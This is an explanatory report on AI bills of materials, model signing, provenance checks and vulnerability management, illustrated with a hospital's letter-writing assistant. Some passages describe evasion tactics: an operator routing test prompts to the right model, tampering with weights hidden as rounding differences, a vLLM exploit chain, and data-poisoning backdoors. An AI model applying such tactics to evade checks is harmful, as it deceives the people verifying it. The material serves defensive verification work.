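Few people will write these files by hand. The best-known generator for models is the OWASP AIBOM Generator. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) describes it as a core part of the foundation's work on generative AI security. When a user enters the name of a Hugging Face model, the tool reads the model card, configuration files and the rest of the repository, sorts the information into fields and produces a CycloneDX file. It also scores the file's completeness and provides a checklist of fields.

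The name, revision and list of files are easy to fill in because they come straight from the site, and a configuration file usually gives the model's architecture. Limitations and data sources are harder because developers describe them in prose, if at all. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite earlier work showing that over 60% of models and 70% of datasets on Hugging Face lack a complete card. At the multinational company, the team could fill only 40% of the fields for other developers' models from web pages and programming interfaces. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, tested another Hugging Face generator on 312 models. It retrieved the essential fields but ran into incomplete metadata and model cards that followed no standard. The larger study of 97,500 generated records found the same gaps.

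The OWASP tool covers models hosted on Hugging Face, which is a further problem for the hospital's vendor because its letter model is private. Pitloom, which SPDX added to its list of tools in October 2026, reads metadata from common types of model file and from Python projects, and writes SPDX 3. It would help the vendor document the libraries and the weights, but a model file is unlikely to record that staff checked 400 letters by hand.

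These percentages count filled fields, whether or not the contents are true, so a tool that copies the wrong licence from a model card scores as well as one that copies the right licence. The CycloneDX guide's official sample record for Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba, gives the training approach as "supervised", although the guide's definition of "self-supervised" (predicting parts of the data from other parts) fits a language model much better. A format checker would accept either value because both are on the permitted list. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that compares several sources for the same model and flags conflicts, for example over licences. This seems a more promising way to catch errors than counting fields.

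When an author leaves out an optional field in either format, the reader can't tell whether the tool failed to find the fact, the vendor withheld it or nobody ever knew it. SPDX has an explicit "no assertion" value for some fields, but for licences the ISO draft prescribes the same value whether the author tried and failed to find out, never tried, or deliberately gave no information. An SPDX author who wants to follow CISA's rule on unknown and withheld facts has to say in a comment which applies. The vendor's note that it asked the maker of Base-8B and got no reply would also go there.

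### Choosing a format and converting between them

Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write SPDX, say that organisations tend to prefer it for licences, provenance and governance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks while they build software. Their description is fair to both formats and fits the formats' origins. SPDX describes datasets and the relationships between items in more detail. CycloneDX is simpler to read, and its current version, including the AI fields, is already a formal standard. However, its model-card section is dated. OWASP CycloneDX says it modelled the section on an early Google toolkit, one of the few examples available at the time, and plans significant improvements.

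For the hospital's vendor, the choice probably depends on which format its customers' software can read. The vendor can convert its record for customers who want the other format, but the two formats don't match exactly.

The vendor would lose some of the links if it converted its record from SPDX to CycloneDX. SPDX separates `trainedOn` from `testedOn`, while CycloneDX puts training and evaluation datasets in a single list. The distinction matters to anyone checking that the vendor didn't test its model on the same letters it learned from.

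In the other direction, from CycloneDX to SPDX, the converter has to put some structured data into text. CycloneDX can record in separate fields that a speech model gets 3.2% of words wrong on general English, with a confidence interval of 3.0 to 3.5%, but an SPDX metric has only a name and a value. CycloneDX also has separate fields for the groups a model might harm, how it might harm them, and what the developer has done about it. SPDX 3.0 has no equivalent set. The SPDX draft includes an extension that carries over CycloneDX's custom properties, but the draft also requires a version, a supplier and a release date for every model. If a CycloneDX author has given only the base model's name, the converter has to look up the missing facts or produce an invalid file.

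A converted file also needs a new signature, because the author's signature covers only the original. A vendor with both kinds of customer would do better to generate both files from its own build and training records.

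## Checking that the record is true

A format checker accepts any well-formed record, including a false one. The hospital can check some of the vendor's entries itself, such as whether the files it received match the ones listed in the record. For most of the rest, including how the vendor trained the model, the hospital relies on signed statements from people who were there.

### Hashing, listing and signing the files

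The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, published for the Open Source Security Foundation. The vendor starts by hashing each file. SHA-256, the usual algorithm, turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

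The table shows the first four digits for the weight files at three stages, all invented.

| Version | Weight files | Total size | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-8B, as downloaded | 4 | 16 GB | 9c1e, 07af, d3b2, 61f8 |
| Letter model 2.3, after fine-tuning | 4 | 16 GB | 52b7, c904, 1ae6, f03d |
| Letter model 2.3, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 1 | about 4 GB | e80d |

A hash identifies a file but can't prove what the file was derived from. The hashes listed here don't link one row to the next, and the letter model's hashes are no closer to Base-8B's than to those of an unrelated file.

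Next, the vendor's signing program puts the names and hashes of all seven files (four of weights, three of configuration) into one list, the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises against signing each file separately because customers would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could end up in mismatched versions. With a single signed list, nobody can combine new weights with an old configuration file unnoticed.

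The program then arranges the list in a fixed order and layout, so that the same list always produces the same bytes, and signs those bytes with the vendor's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. The list uses the in-toto statement format, which is common for signed claims about software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a subject (here the files and their hashes), a type of claim and the claim itself. The program stores the signed list in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

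A private key can leak, as LiteLLM's master key did. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to keep one. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate. The service records the event in a public log whose entries can't be changed or removed. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. An attacker who takes over the vendor's account can still sign a model, but the vendor may notice the signature in the log.

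### Checking the files on receipt

The hospital first needs the vendor's public key, or the account name the vendor signs with, from a source it trusts. It then checks the signature on the manifest. Finally, it hashes the seven files on its own disk, compares the results with the list, and rejects the delivery if any of them don't match.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the model and the signature. Someone who controlled that service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. A hospital would do better to have the key or account name written into the purchase contract. NVIDIA also suggests checking the hash of the verification program, which is sensible because the program comes from PyPI, the registry that carried the malicious LiteLLM releases.

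The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking model files straight after download and again just before loading them. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers. Kubernetes installations can check the signature on a program's package before starting it, but the weights are usually downloaded afterwards from ordinary online storage, and this check doesn't cover them. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that signatures must still be checked manually at that point. He has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used program for serving models. In his measurements, hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Another program with access to the same storage could still alter the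 weights after the check.

Developers' use of model signing is growing from a small base. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. It gives the example of its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, not that Meta approved it. The AI/ML Working Group's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and Cohere as other adopters. The group wants more model-sharing sites to support signing and is working on a way to record lineage. Version 1.1.1 of the signing program was still labelled "alpha".

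### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the hospital knows that whoever controlled the vendor's key or account signed this exact list, and that the files on its disk are the ones listed. It doesn't know whether that person worked for the vendor or had stolen the key or account. It also doesn't know whether the rest of the record is true.

Suppose the vendor writes that it fine-tuned the model on 40,000 letters from three hospitals, but it also used 5,000 letters that a fourth hospital had sent for troubleshooting. If the vendor signs that record, the signature will still be valid. Even a record that is true in every detail could describe a model that learned an outdated dose from the 40,000 letters.

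A signature on a false record still has some value because the vendor can't easily deny making the claim. The Coalition for Secure AI bases its approach on this. Buyers decide whose claims to accept, and they stop trusting anyone whose claim turns out to be false. The coalition goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signed false statement would be strong evidence against the vendor.

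All of this depends on cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the public can't tell whether signatures are affected. They write that they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

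Model signatures mostly use older algorithms. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes work that lets Sigstore's users change algorithms. The developers also wrote trial versions of two quantum-resistant algorithms. Switching to these will require substantial resources because the new keys and signatures are "orders of magnitude larger", according to *Simplicity through Transparency*, a talk at the Transparency.dev Summit. Sigstore still uses the older version of its public log by default, partly to avoid disrupting users before the switch, and has not yet published its full plans. Vendors that sign records today will probably need to sign them again.

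### Signed statements about how a file was made

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was built, from which sources and on which system. The usual standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2. Build Level 1 requires a statement about the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 requires that service to be hardened so that even the people running a build can't easily forge the statement. Version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for protecting source code.

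These statements would help the hospital's vendor check its serving library. If an attacker uploads a version that the project's build service never made, as in the March attack on LiteLLM, the statement will be missing or wrong. In the October attack, a build statement could have helped only if it named the repository the pipeline actually used and customers' software compared that name character by character.

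SLSA leaves two gaps that matter for the hospital. It does not protect against a malicious producer who keeps the source code private. Its levels also cover a product but not its dependencies, so the vendor could reach Level 3 with a base model that nobody has checked.

Work on applying the levels to models is at an early stage. The AI/ML Working Group has started a project on it and points out that models have longer development chains than most software. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a developer posting as ralphbean notes that a model signature, a build attestation and a bill of materials can all use the same format, the in-toto statement. The vendor could therefore attach all three to the same seven hashes.

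### TAIBOM's chain of statements

Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM to link such statements from the training data to the running system. In the hospital example, the vendor would first hash and sign the collection of letters, then the training code together with its SBOM. Next, it would sign a description of the training run that refers to both. It would then hash and sign the new weights and link them to that run. Finally, it would sign a description of the deployed assistant, with references to the weights, their configuration and the serving code.

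An auditor can follow the links backwards from the assistant and recompute each hash. If someone replaced a letter after the vendor signed the collection, the hash would no longer match. If the training code turns out to have a flaw, the auditor can follow the same links forwards to every model it produced.

The chain can't show that the training run used only the signed letters. The vendor in the earlier example could sign the 40,000 letters, train on 45,000 and link the resulting weights to the smaller collection, and every hash would match. For the same reason, the paper's claim that TAIBOM supports the detection of poisoned data holds only for changes made after signing. If the data was already poisoned, the vendor would sign it in that state and the hashes would still match.

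The TAIBOM paper evaluates its design against model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoning, detecting tampering and tracing vulnerabilities. The toolkit is public, but the paper reports no measurements, so the comparison shows which features each scheme has, not how often TAIBOM detects problems. The comparison is also a little unfair to SPDX. SPDX 3.0 has separate links for training and testing datasets, but the paper says SPDX can't express which of the two purposes a dataset served.

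The TAIBOM paper acknowledges two open problems. TAIBOM has no procedure yet for withdrawing trust from a compromised component and everything built on it. Hashing petabytes of data is also slow, so the paper suggests signing a sample of the blocks, which would weaken the guarantee considerably. If the vendor hashed a random 1% of its letters, someone who altered a single letter would have a 99% chance of escaping notice.

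### A verifiable AIBOM for research facilities

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to create the record while the model runs. The system is meant for trusted research environments, secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Small programs list the libraries and model files the job loads, hash the model, the software container and the results, and look up known vulnerabilities. The system then signs the whole record, whose format extends CycloneDX 1.5.

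Programs that record what a job loads have an advantage over a form filled in afterwards, which depends on what the job's author remembers. The researchers tested this approach mainly by replaying analyses in controlled conditions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding format errors in 25 records | All found |
| Rebuilding the software at four facilities | 98.7% match |
| Matching components to known vulnerabilities in 17 workflows | 96.2% of reported matches were correct; the system found 91.4% of the true ones |
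| Analyst's time per check | 41 minutes, down from 110 |

The figures are encouraging for a facility that wants to repeat an analysis, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a vendor's record is honest. The vulnerability test measures how well the system looks up known flaws, and the system missed about one in twelve. The main test case was a cancer-prediction model much simpler than a language model.

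The paper's sample record also shows that training data can be called "verifiable" when little about it can be checked. The record identifies the dataset by a name and a reference number, without a hash, so nobody could use it to detect a changed dataset. The public key is in the same file as the signature, so a forger could replace both. The short checking script accepts any text as a hash and doesn't require a signature. A facility could fix these problems fairly easily, but it shouldn't copy the sample as it stands.

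### Whether one model derives from another

The hospital may want to run the 4-bit version of the letter model on a smaller computer. If another company compressed the model, that company can sign the new file, but its signature doesn't show that the file came from the vendor's weights. A dishonest company could tamper with the model and still produce a valid signature.

The strict test is to compress the full-size weights again and compare the new file's hash with the old one's. If the files match bit for bit, the compressed model came from those weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists what the test requires: the full-size weights, the compression recipe, the calibration data that shows which weights matter most, the non-weight parts such as the chat template, and the computing environment.

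In August 2026, researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and could assess 198. They could obtain the weights and calibration data for 148. None recorded the computing environment, partly because the format has no field for it, so none of the 198 disclosed enough for the test.

Rebuilding the files is still possible. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. They then worked out the missing details, chiefly a compiler setting that determines how the computer rounds when it multiplies and adds. With these, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm. One choice of the setting gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of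 quality. This check would become much easier if the makers of compression tools adopted that choice as the default.

Approximate matching is a poor substitute for exact matching. When the computing environments differ, someone could randomly alter up to about 0.2% of the weights (16 million in the letter model) and the changes would pass for rounding differences. The Liu and Tsai statistics did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that turns words into numbers. Even an exact match doesn't help if someone prepared the full-size weights so that compressing them honestly produces a harmful model.

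Spot checks, in which an auditor recomputes only some blocks of the file, are effective against widespread tampering. If someone altered one block in a thousand, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 random blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. A single altered block in a large file would almost certainly go undetected.

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than compression, because the auditor would need the 40,000 confidential letters and repeated training runs rarely produce identical weights. An auditor who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights show little relation. A close match is therefore strong evidence that the letter model and Base-8B are related, but it doesn't show which came first. A weak match is less conclusive,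 because a vendor could hide the connection by reordering the model's internal units without changing its answers.

### Which data a model was trained on

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that developers lack an efficient way to tie signed statements about training data to the resulting models. An outsider can still test whether a model was trained on particular documents, because a model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it.

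Suppose the fourth hospital prepares in advance to check whether the vendor trains on letters it sends for troubleshooting. It writes 200 pairs of similar letters and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which letter to send and which to keep. When the next model comes out, the hospital measures how well the model predicts each letter. If the vendor kept its promise, the model should predict the sent letter better in about 100 pairs. A result of 120 or more would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

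The coin toss rules out other explanations, such as the sent letters being more typical, so the test's false-alarm rate is known. Its miss rate is unknown. A model that saw each letter once may show no measurable trace of it, so a result near 100 wouldn't clear the vendor. The hospital also needs access to the model's word probabilities, which many online services don't provide. The test works only for documents the tester holds, so it is nearly useless for finding out what else went into Base-8B.

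Knowing the training data wouldn't be enough to determine whether the model is safe, either. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Which model an online service is running

If the vendor hosted the assistant, the hospital would have no files to hash. It could instead send the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the documented model, with both set to choose the most likely word each time, and compare the answers.

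Small differences in hardware can change an occasional answer, so a single mismatch proves little. If an honest service differed from the reference on 1% of prompts and a substituted model on 5%, a hospital testing 60 prompts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch from the substitute, but also a 45% chance of seeing one from the honest service. If it tested 500 prompts and accepted up to 12 mismatches, the chance of rejecting the honest service and the chance of accepting the substitute would each be below 1%. The real rates depend on the model and the service, and the hospital would have to measure the honest rate on a service it knows to be honest.

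A dishonest operator could defeat the test by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the right model. The hospital can make this harder by mixing the test prompts into its ordinary requests. The hospital still needs a reference copy of the model, which the makers of closed models don't provide.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that the service sign every output together with the identity of the model that produced it. The proposal is a single-author draft and has not been adopted as a standard. The signatures would give the hospital a record it could use to hold the operator accountable, but an operator that swaps models could also sign outputs with the wrong model's identity.

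Trusted hardware addresses that problem by producing a signature the operator doesn't control. Some processors have a protected area that can hash the software loaded into it and sign the result with a key built into the chip. If that software also hashes the weights, the hospital can compare the signed values with the vendor's record before it sends a prompt. The hospital's connection has to end inside the protected area, because otherwise the operator could present signed values from one machine and answer prompts from another.

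The hospital must then trust the chip maker, and researchers have extracted secret keys from such chips. The hospital must also check what the hardware protects. According to Kliukovkin, KServe can decrypt models inside a protected area, but this only controls who can read a model and doesn't show that the model is the right one.

The same hardware could in principle cover training by signing a statement that a certain program read the 40,000 letters, identified by their hash, and produced the letter model's weights. This would expose a vendor that secretly added 5,000 more letters. But the developer has to set this up before training starts, so the hardware can't produce such a statement for a model that already exists, such as Base-8B.

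## Using the record when a component turns out to be faulty

When someone announces a fault in a component, the hospital's security team matches the component's identifier against its vendors' records, follows the dependency links to every product that contains it, and decides whether the fault matters in each one. The vendor then fixes, replaces or withdraws the component. The search can take minutes for ordinary code, but for a dataset it may fail completely because the vendor left information out of the record months earlier.

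### A flaw in the serving library

Suppose that in February 2026 the hospital was running an earlier version of its assistant that used vLLM 0.12.0, a real open-source serving library that runs language models. That month, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) described a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The title is the flaw's number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard catalogue of software flaws. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

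The hospital's scanner looks for such flaws by comparing identifiers. The vendor's record lists the library as `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.12.0`. A machine-readable advisory, such as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* on another vLLM flaw, gives the package's identifier and the versions that introduced and fixed the flaw. The February flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, so the assistant's library matches.

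The record helps with a faulty component only if it gives exact versions. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two common SBOM tools on an OpenAI library whose project file named 15 dependencies, many with only a range of acceptable versions. Both tools found five. With a lock file, which lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, both found 32. The vendor should therefore generate its record from a lock file.

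Next, the team follows the links from vLLM to every product that includes it, possibly under another name. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the US government's entry for the flaw, lists several Red Hat products that contain vLLM, including AI Inference Server. If another of the hospital's vendors had built on AI Inference Server and listed only that name, a search for "vllm" would miss the vendor's product.

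The team then has to decide whether the assistant is exposed. In the attack, an invalid image triggers an error message that reveals a memory address, which reduces the guesses an attacker needs to work out the memory layout from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker then exploits a flaw in a video decoder. According to GitLab, servers that don't run a video model are not affected. The hospital can see under the model's input-output properties that the assistant accepts only text, so the assistant can keep running until the vendor upgrades the library in the next release.

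If the assistant did accept video, the vendor would have to upgrade to 0.14.1 at once. Any legal deadline for reporting the flaw would apply separately from the upgrade. Until the upgrade arrived, the hospital could cut off outside access to the server or switch the assistant off. Requiring an access key wouldn't be enough, because the attack can work before the server checks the key.

### Telling customers whether they are exposed

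The vendor can spare its customers this analysis with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice that a product is affected by a vulnerability, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*, a 2025 study of GitHub projects, notes the usual advice to keep VEX in a separate document linked to the SBOM.

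Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a way of communicating. It moves the work from the customer to the producer, and the format provides no way to check the producer's answer. The hospital can check this answer against the record, but it usually couldn't check a claim that the assistant never calls a certain function.

Suppliers can now also put such information in the CVE entry. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, launched on 1 April, in which suppliers report whether an upstream flaw affects their products. Red Hat did this for the vLLM flaw and was still changing its entries on 29 June, almost five months after the disclosure. A hospital that checked the entries only once could have acted on outdated information.

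NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) covers a flaw in every vLLM version before 0.22.0, so a hospital that had upgraded to 0.14.1 would have had to repeat the process in June. Attackers could exploit the flaw by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face. The attack works only when Python runs in a particular optimised mode, so the hospital would again have had to check its settings. NVD received the entry on 22 June and added the product identifier and version range two days later, so a scanner that relied on NVD's identifier would have missed the flaw until then.

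Most matches are harmless. Zhou and colleagues examined 113 alerts from 16 open-source projects by hand and confirmed only nine. In most of the other cases, the project never used the vulnerable code. Checking which functions each project called cut the list to 42 without losing any of the nine. The sample is small and leaves out projects with 20 or more alerts, so the 92% false-alarm rate may not hold elsewhere. Automating the function check is difficult because most advisories don't name the vulnerable functions. Advisories for the Go programming language do, and an automated check of Go projects reduced 121 alerts to 31.

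### A fault in a public dataset

Suppose the vendor trains version 2.4 of the letter model on its 40,000 letters and DoseQA-Clean, a public set of 12,000 questions and answers about medicines. DoseQA-Clean is a tidied-up version of an older set, DoseQA. (Both are invented.) A pharmacist then discovers that 90 answers in DoseQA give ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner, and posts a warning on DoseQA's web page.

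The hospital's scanner won't find this because the warning has no CVE number or version range, and it names a dataset that the vendor never downloaded. To connect the warning to the assistant, someone needs a record showing that the assistant includes model 2.4, that the vendor trained the model on DoseQA-Clean, and that DoseQA-Clean derives from DoseQA. If the vendor wrote only "public medical data", the record isn't enough to make that connection.

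Faults spread between real datasets in this way. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) traced problems from Omni-MATH, a mathematics test, into training datasets. DeepScaleR contained 3,502 of 4,406 test problems. Skywork-OR1, which draws on DeepScaleR, contained 4,265, and another dataset draws on Skywork-OR1. A developer who trained a model on that dataset might not realise that the training data included test problems.

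Few datasets have records that reveal such links. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) could identify them for only 68 of 2,406 datasets. The links from models to datasets are also incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) could connect only about 40,000 of 152,000 Hugging Face models to a named training dataset, even when it counted the datasets of each model's ancestors.

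Withdrawing a faulty dataset doesn't necessarily stop people from using it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes "zombie datasets", including six popular ones that stayed in use after being deprecated for problems such as privacy violations and lack of consent. Some remain part of other datasets.

Once the vendor has found the link, it can test whether the model repeats the error by having it draft 300 letters about the blood thinner. A single tenfold dose would show that it does. If none appeared, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which is too high for a drug like this.

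Deleting the 90 answers from the dataset doesn't change the weights. The quickest repair is to go back to version 2.3, which the vendor trained without DoseQA-Clean. A filter that compares every dose with the hospital's drug list would also help, but only with this kind of error. To keep the benefits of version 2.4, the vendor would have to remove the bad answers, fine-tune Base-8B again, and repeat the tests, hashes, signature and record. If the fault were in Base-8B's training data, the vendor couldn't afford to retrain that model and would have to wait for its maker to fix it or switch to another base model.

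### Why models fit badly into vulnerability databases

A typical CVE entry names a product, a range of versions and a fix, but a fault in a model often has none of these. Fine-tuned descendants have their own names and version numbers, so a version range for the parent model doesn't cover them. There may also be no patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes experts discussing whether the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready can work for AI. It reports only one known CVE entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022, for a spam filter.

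NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVE entries for models would be a mistake. Almost any model can be manipulated by a malicious prompt or leak some of its training data, so users could not act on a separate CVE number for each model. The fixable flaw is usually in the application that exposes the model or the framework that loads it. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor.

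This is a reasonable way to handle malicious prompts, but a CVE number also gives everyone the same term to search for, which would be useful even without a patch. The exception also wouldn't cover DoseQA, since nobody poisoned it on purpose. CVE is for security flaws, and an honest mistake about a dose probably isn't one, however dangerous.

The CVE Program has mostly taken the same view as NVIDIA. According to the security company Zafran, the program's AI working group dates from August 2024 and concluded early on that a prompt that merely gets past a filter generally shouldn't receive a CVE number, while one that exposes personal data can. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 1 October record the group's finding, in a draft playbook, that most problems arise in applications of models. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* gives an example in which malicious prompts could extract private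 material from the software platform GitLab. The CVE entry listed the affected versions of GitLab, not of a model.

Separate databases for AI vulnerabilities exist, but they have gaps. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 on the AI Vulnerability Database's website, all from 2022 and 2023. Many flaws may never reach any database, since 36% of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) have no channel for reporting them.

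The security company Protect AI builds a much larger database by scanning the models on Hugging Face. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that 3,757 of the 16,977 models Protect AI had flagged by January were named in public code on GitHub. One, a text classifier with 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. The warning appears only on the original model's page, so users of the other 20 may never see it unless they have a record of which model theirs was built from. The count of 3,757 somewhat overstates the danger, because code can name a model without running it and the most frequently named model exists only for testing.

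### Blocking a component before it runs

The hospital can also use the record before anything goes wrong, by having a program compare each new component with a set of rules and block those that fail. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) built such a check for Kubernetes. It admits model weights only if they come from the site's internal store, carry the operator's signature, and have a signed AIBOM that declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. In a test in October, the check admitted the one model that met the rules and blocked six that each broke one rule. Mikhalev's main example is a correctly signed model that a signature check alone would have admitted, but that this check blocked because its AIBOM declared a different licence.

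The program can assess only what is declared in the AIBOM. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text, which those licences require people to pass on. The label may therefore give users less legal protection than it appears to, but a hospital that required the full text would block nearly every model in that sample.

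After an alert, the hospital can add a rule that blocks the faulty revision and any model whose record lists it as an ancestor. Mikhalev's check runs when a model loads, so the hospital would also have to apply the new rule to models that are already running.

Such checks seem to be rare among developers who use flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 of these developers' Python files and found no sign that the code verified where a model came from. Some of the files explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run on the user's machine. The sample probably makes the field look worse than it is, because more careful developers may have avoided the flagged models.

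### When the record goes stale

If the vendor deletes "flag any dose you are unsure of" from the assistant's standing instructions, the libraries and weights stay the same, but the letters may become more dangerous. The vendor can make such edits visible by keeping the instructions in a file and listing the file's hash. Outside services are harder to track because they can change without notice.

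The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group does not specify how often a record should be renewed. The best interval depends on what changes, and a hospital could reasonably ask for the following.

| What changes | What becomes outdated | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fine-tunes the model again | Version, hashes, training details | Renew before release |
| The vendor edits the standing instructions | The hash of the instructions file | Renew with every edit |
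| A supplier changes a hosted model or search service | Possibly nothing that the record shows | Renew on the supplier's notice; check monthly in case none comes |
| The hospital connects another system | The hospital's internal record | Renew the same day |
| Someone finds a flaw in an unchanged component | The last scan, but not the list of components | Scan again daily |

Daily scans require few resources, and the number of new flaws justifies them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites 174 new CVE entries a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) link the growing number of reports to AI tools that find flaws.

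### Whether organisations use the records they have

The best-known evidence that SBOMs save time comes from the Log4Shell emergency of 2021. Allan Friedman said on a podcast by the security company Delinea that organisations with a lot of SBOM data needed a morning of scripting, while others needed two weeks of searching. Friedman is an SBOM advocate, but his estimate is plausible.

*Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that managing vulnerabilities was the use of SBOMs that researchers mentioned most often, but that most of the studies reported that SBOMs were not widely used. Quality is also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues used GitHub's own tool to generate SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects. None met the US government's 2021 minimum because the suppliers'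 names were missing. However, a scanner can match a component without its supplier's name, and these SBOMs led to more vulnerability matches than those from other tools in nearly every programming language.

Friedman thinks the main weakness is how recipients use SBOMs. "We aren't using this data well enough", he said on the podcast Open Source Security in June 2026. He blamed security companies for not building SBOMs into their products, and said that only one asset-management tool could import them. The host, Josh Bressers, who works for a company that sells SBOM software, described an aircraft manufacturer whose suppliers refuse to provide SBOMs because their contracts don't require them. But he also sees more customers writing the requirement into contracts.

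The G7 agencies acknowledge that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security, and they want organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners, management tools and security advisories. This is already possible for code libraries, if the hospital can handle the false alarms. Hardly any advisories exist for datasets, so for now someone at the vendor has to check the web pages of the datasets it used. The vendor should still record each dataset's lineage from the start, because reconstructing it after a warning may be impossible.

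A hospital with 300 AI products can run a drill to test how well it would trace a faulty component. It picks one software library and one public dataset, asks staff which products depend on each, and times how long they take to answer.

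## Testing a model's safety by an agreed method

The hospital may know exactly which weights it runs and which letters were used to train them, but it still needs a test to find out how often the assistant gets a dose wrong. If every vendor chooses its own questions, prompts and marking scheme, nobody can compare the scores, so testers in several countries have been trying to agree on a method.

The main result so far is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, and covers only automated evaluations. These are existing sets of tasks that a program marks, often with the help of a second AI model. Most measure what a model can do.

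### The agreement and the American draft behind it

The document grew out of a shorter statement, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the Network in 2026. The statement lists eight points on which the members agreed. Evaluators should state their objective, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, match the set-up to the purpose and check their results for faults. They should also describe each evaluation separately, write the headline findings for non-specialists, report uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. The July document turns most of this into instructions but has no advice on testing in several languages, so a hospital that sends letters in Polish or Urdu would have to work out for itself how to test in those languages.

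The Network based its design principles on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and refers evaluators to it for much of the detail on settings, code and AI agents. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version had appeared by early December. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's own document leaves out the interpretation of results, so the draft is the most obvious place for evaluators to find help with that step.

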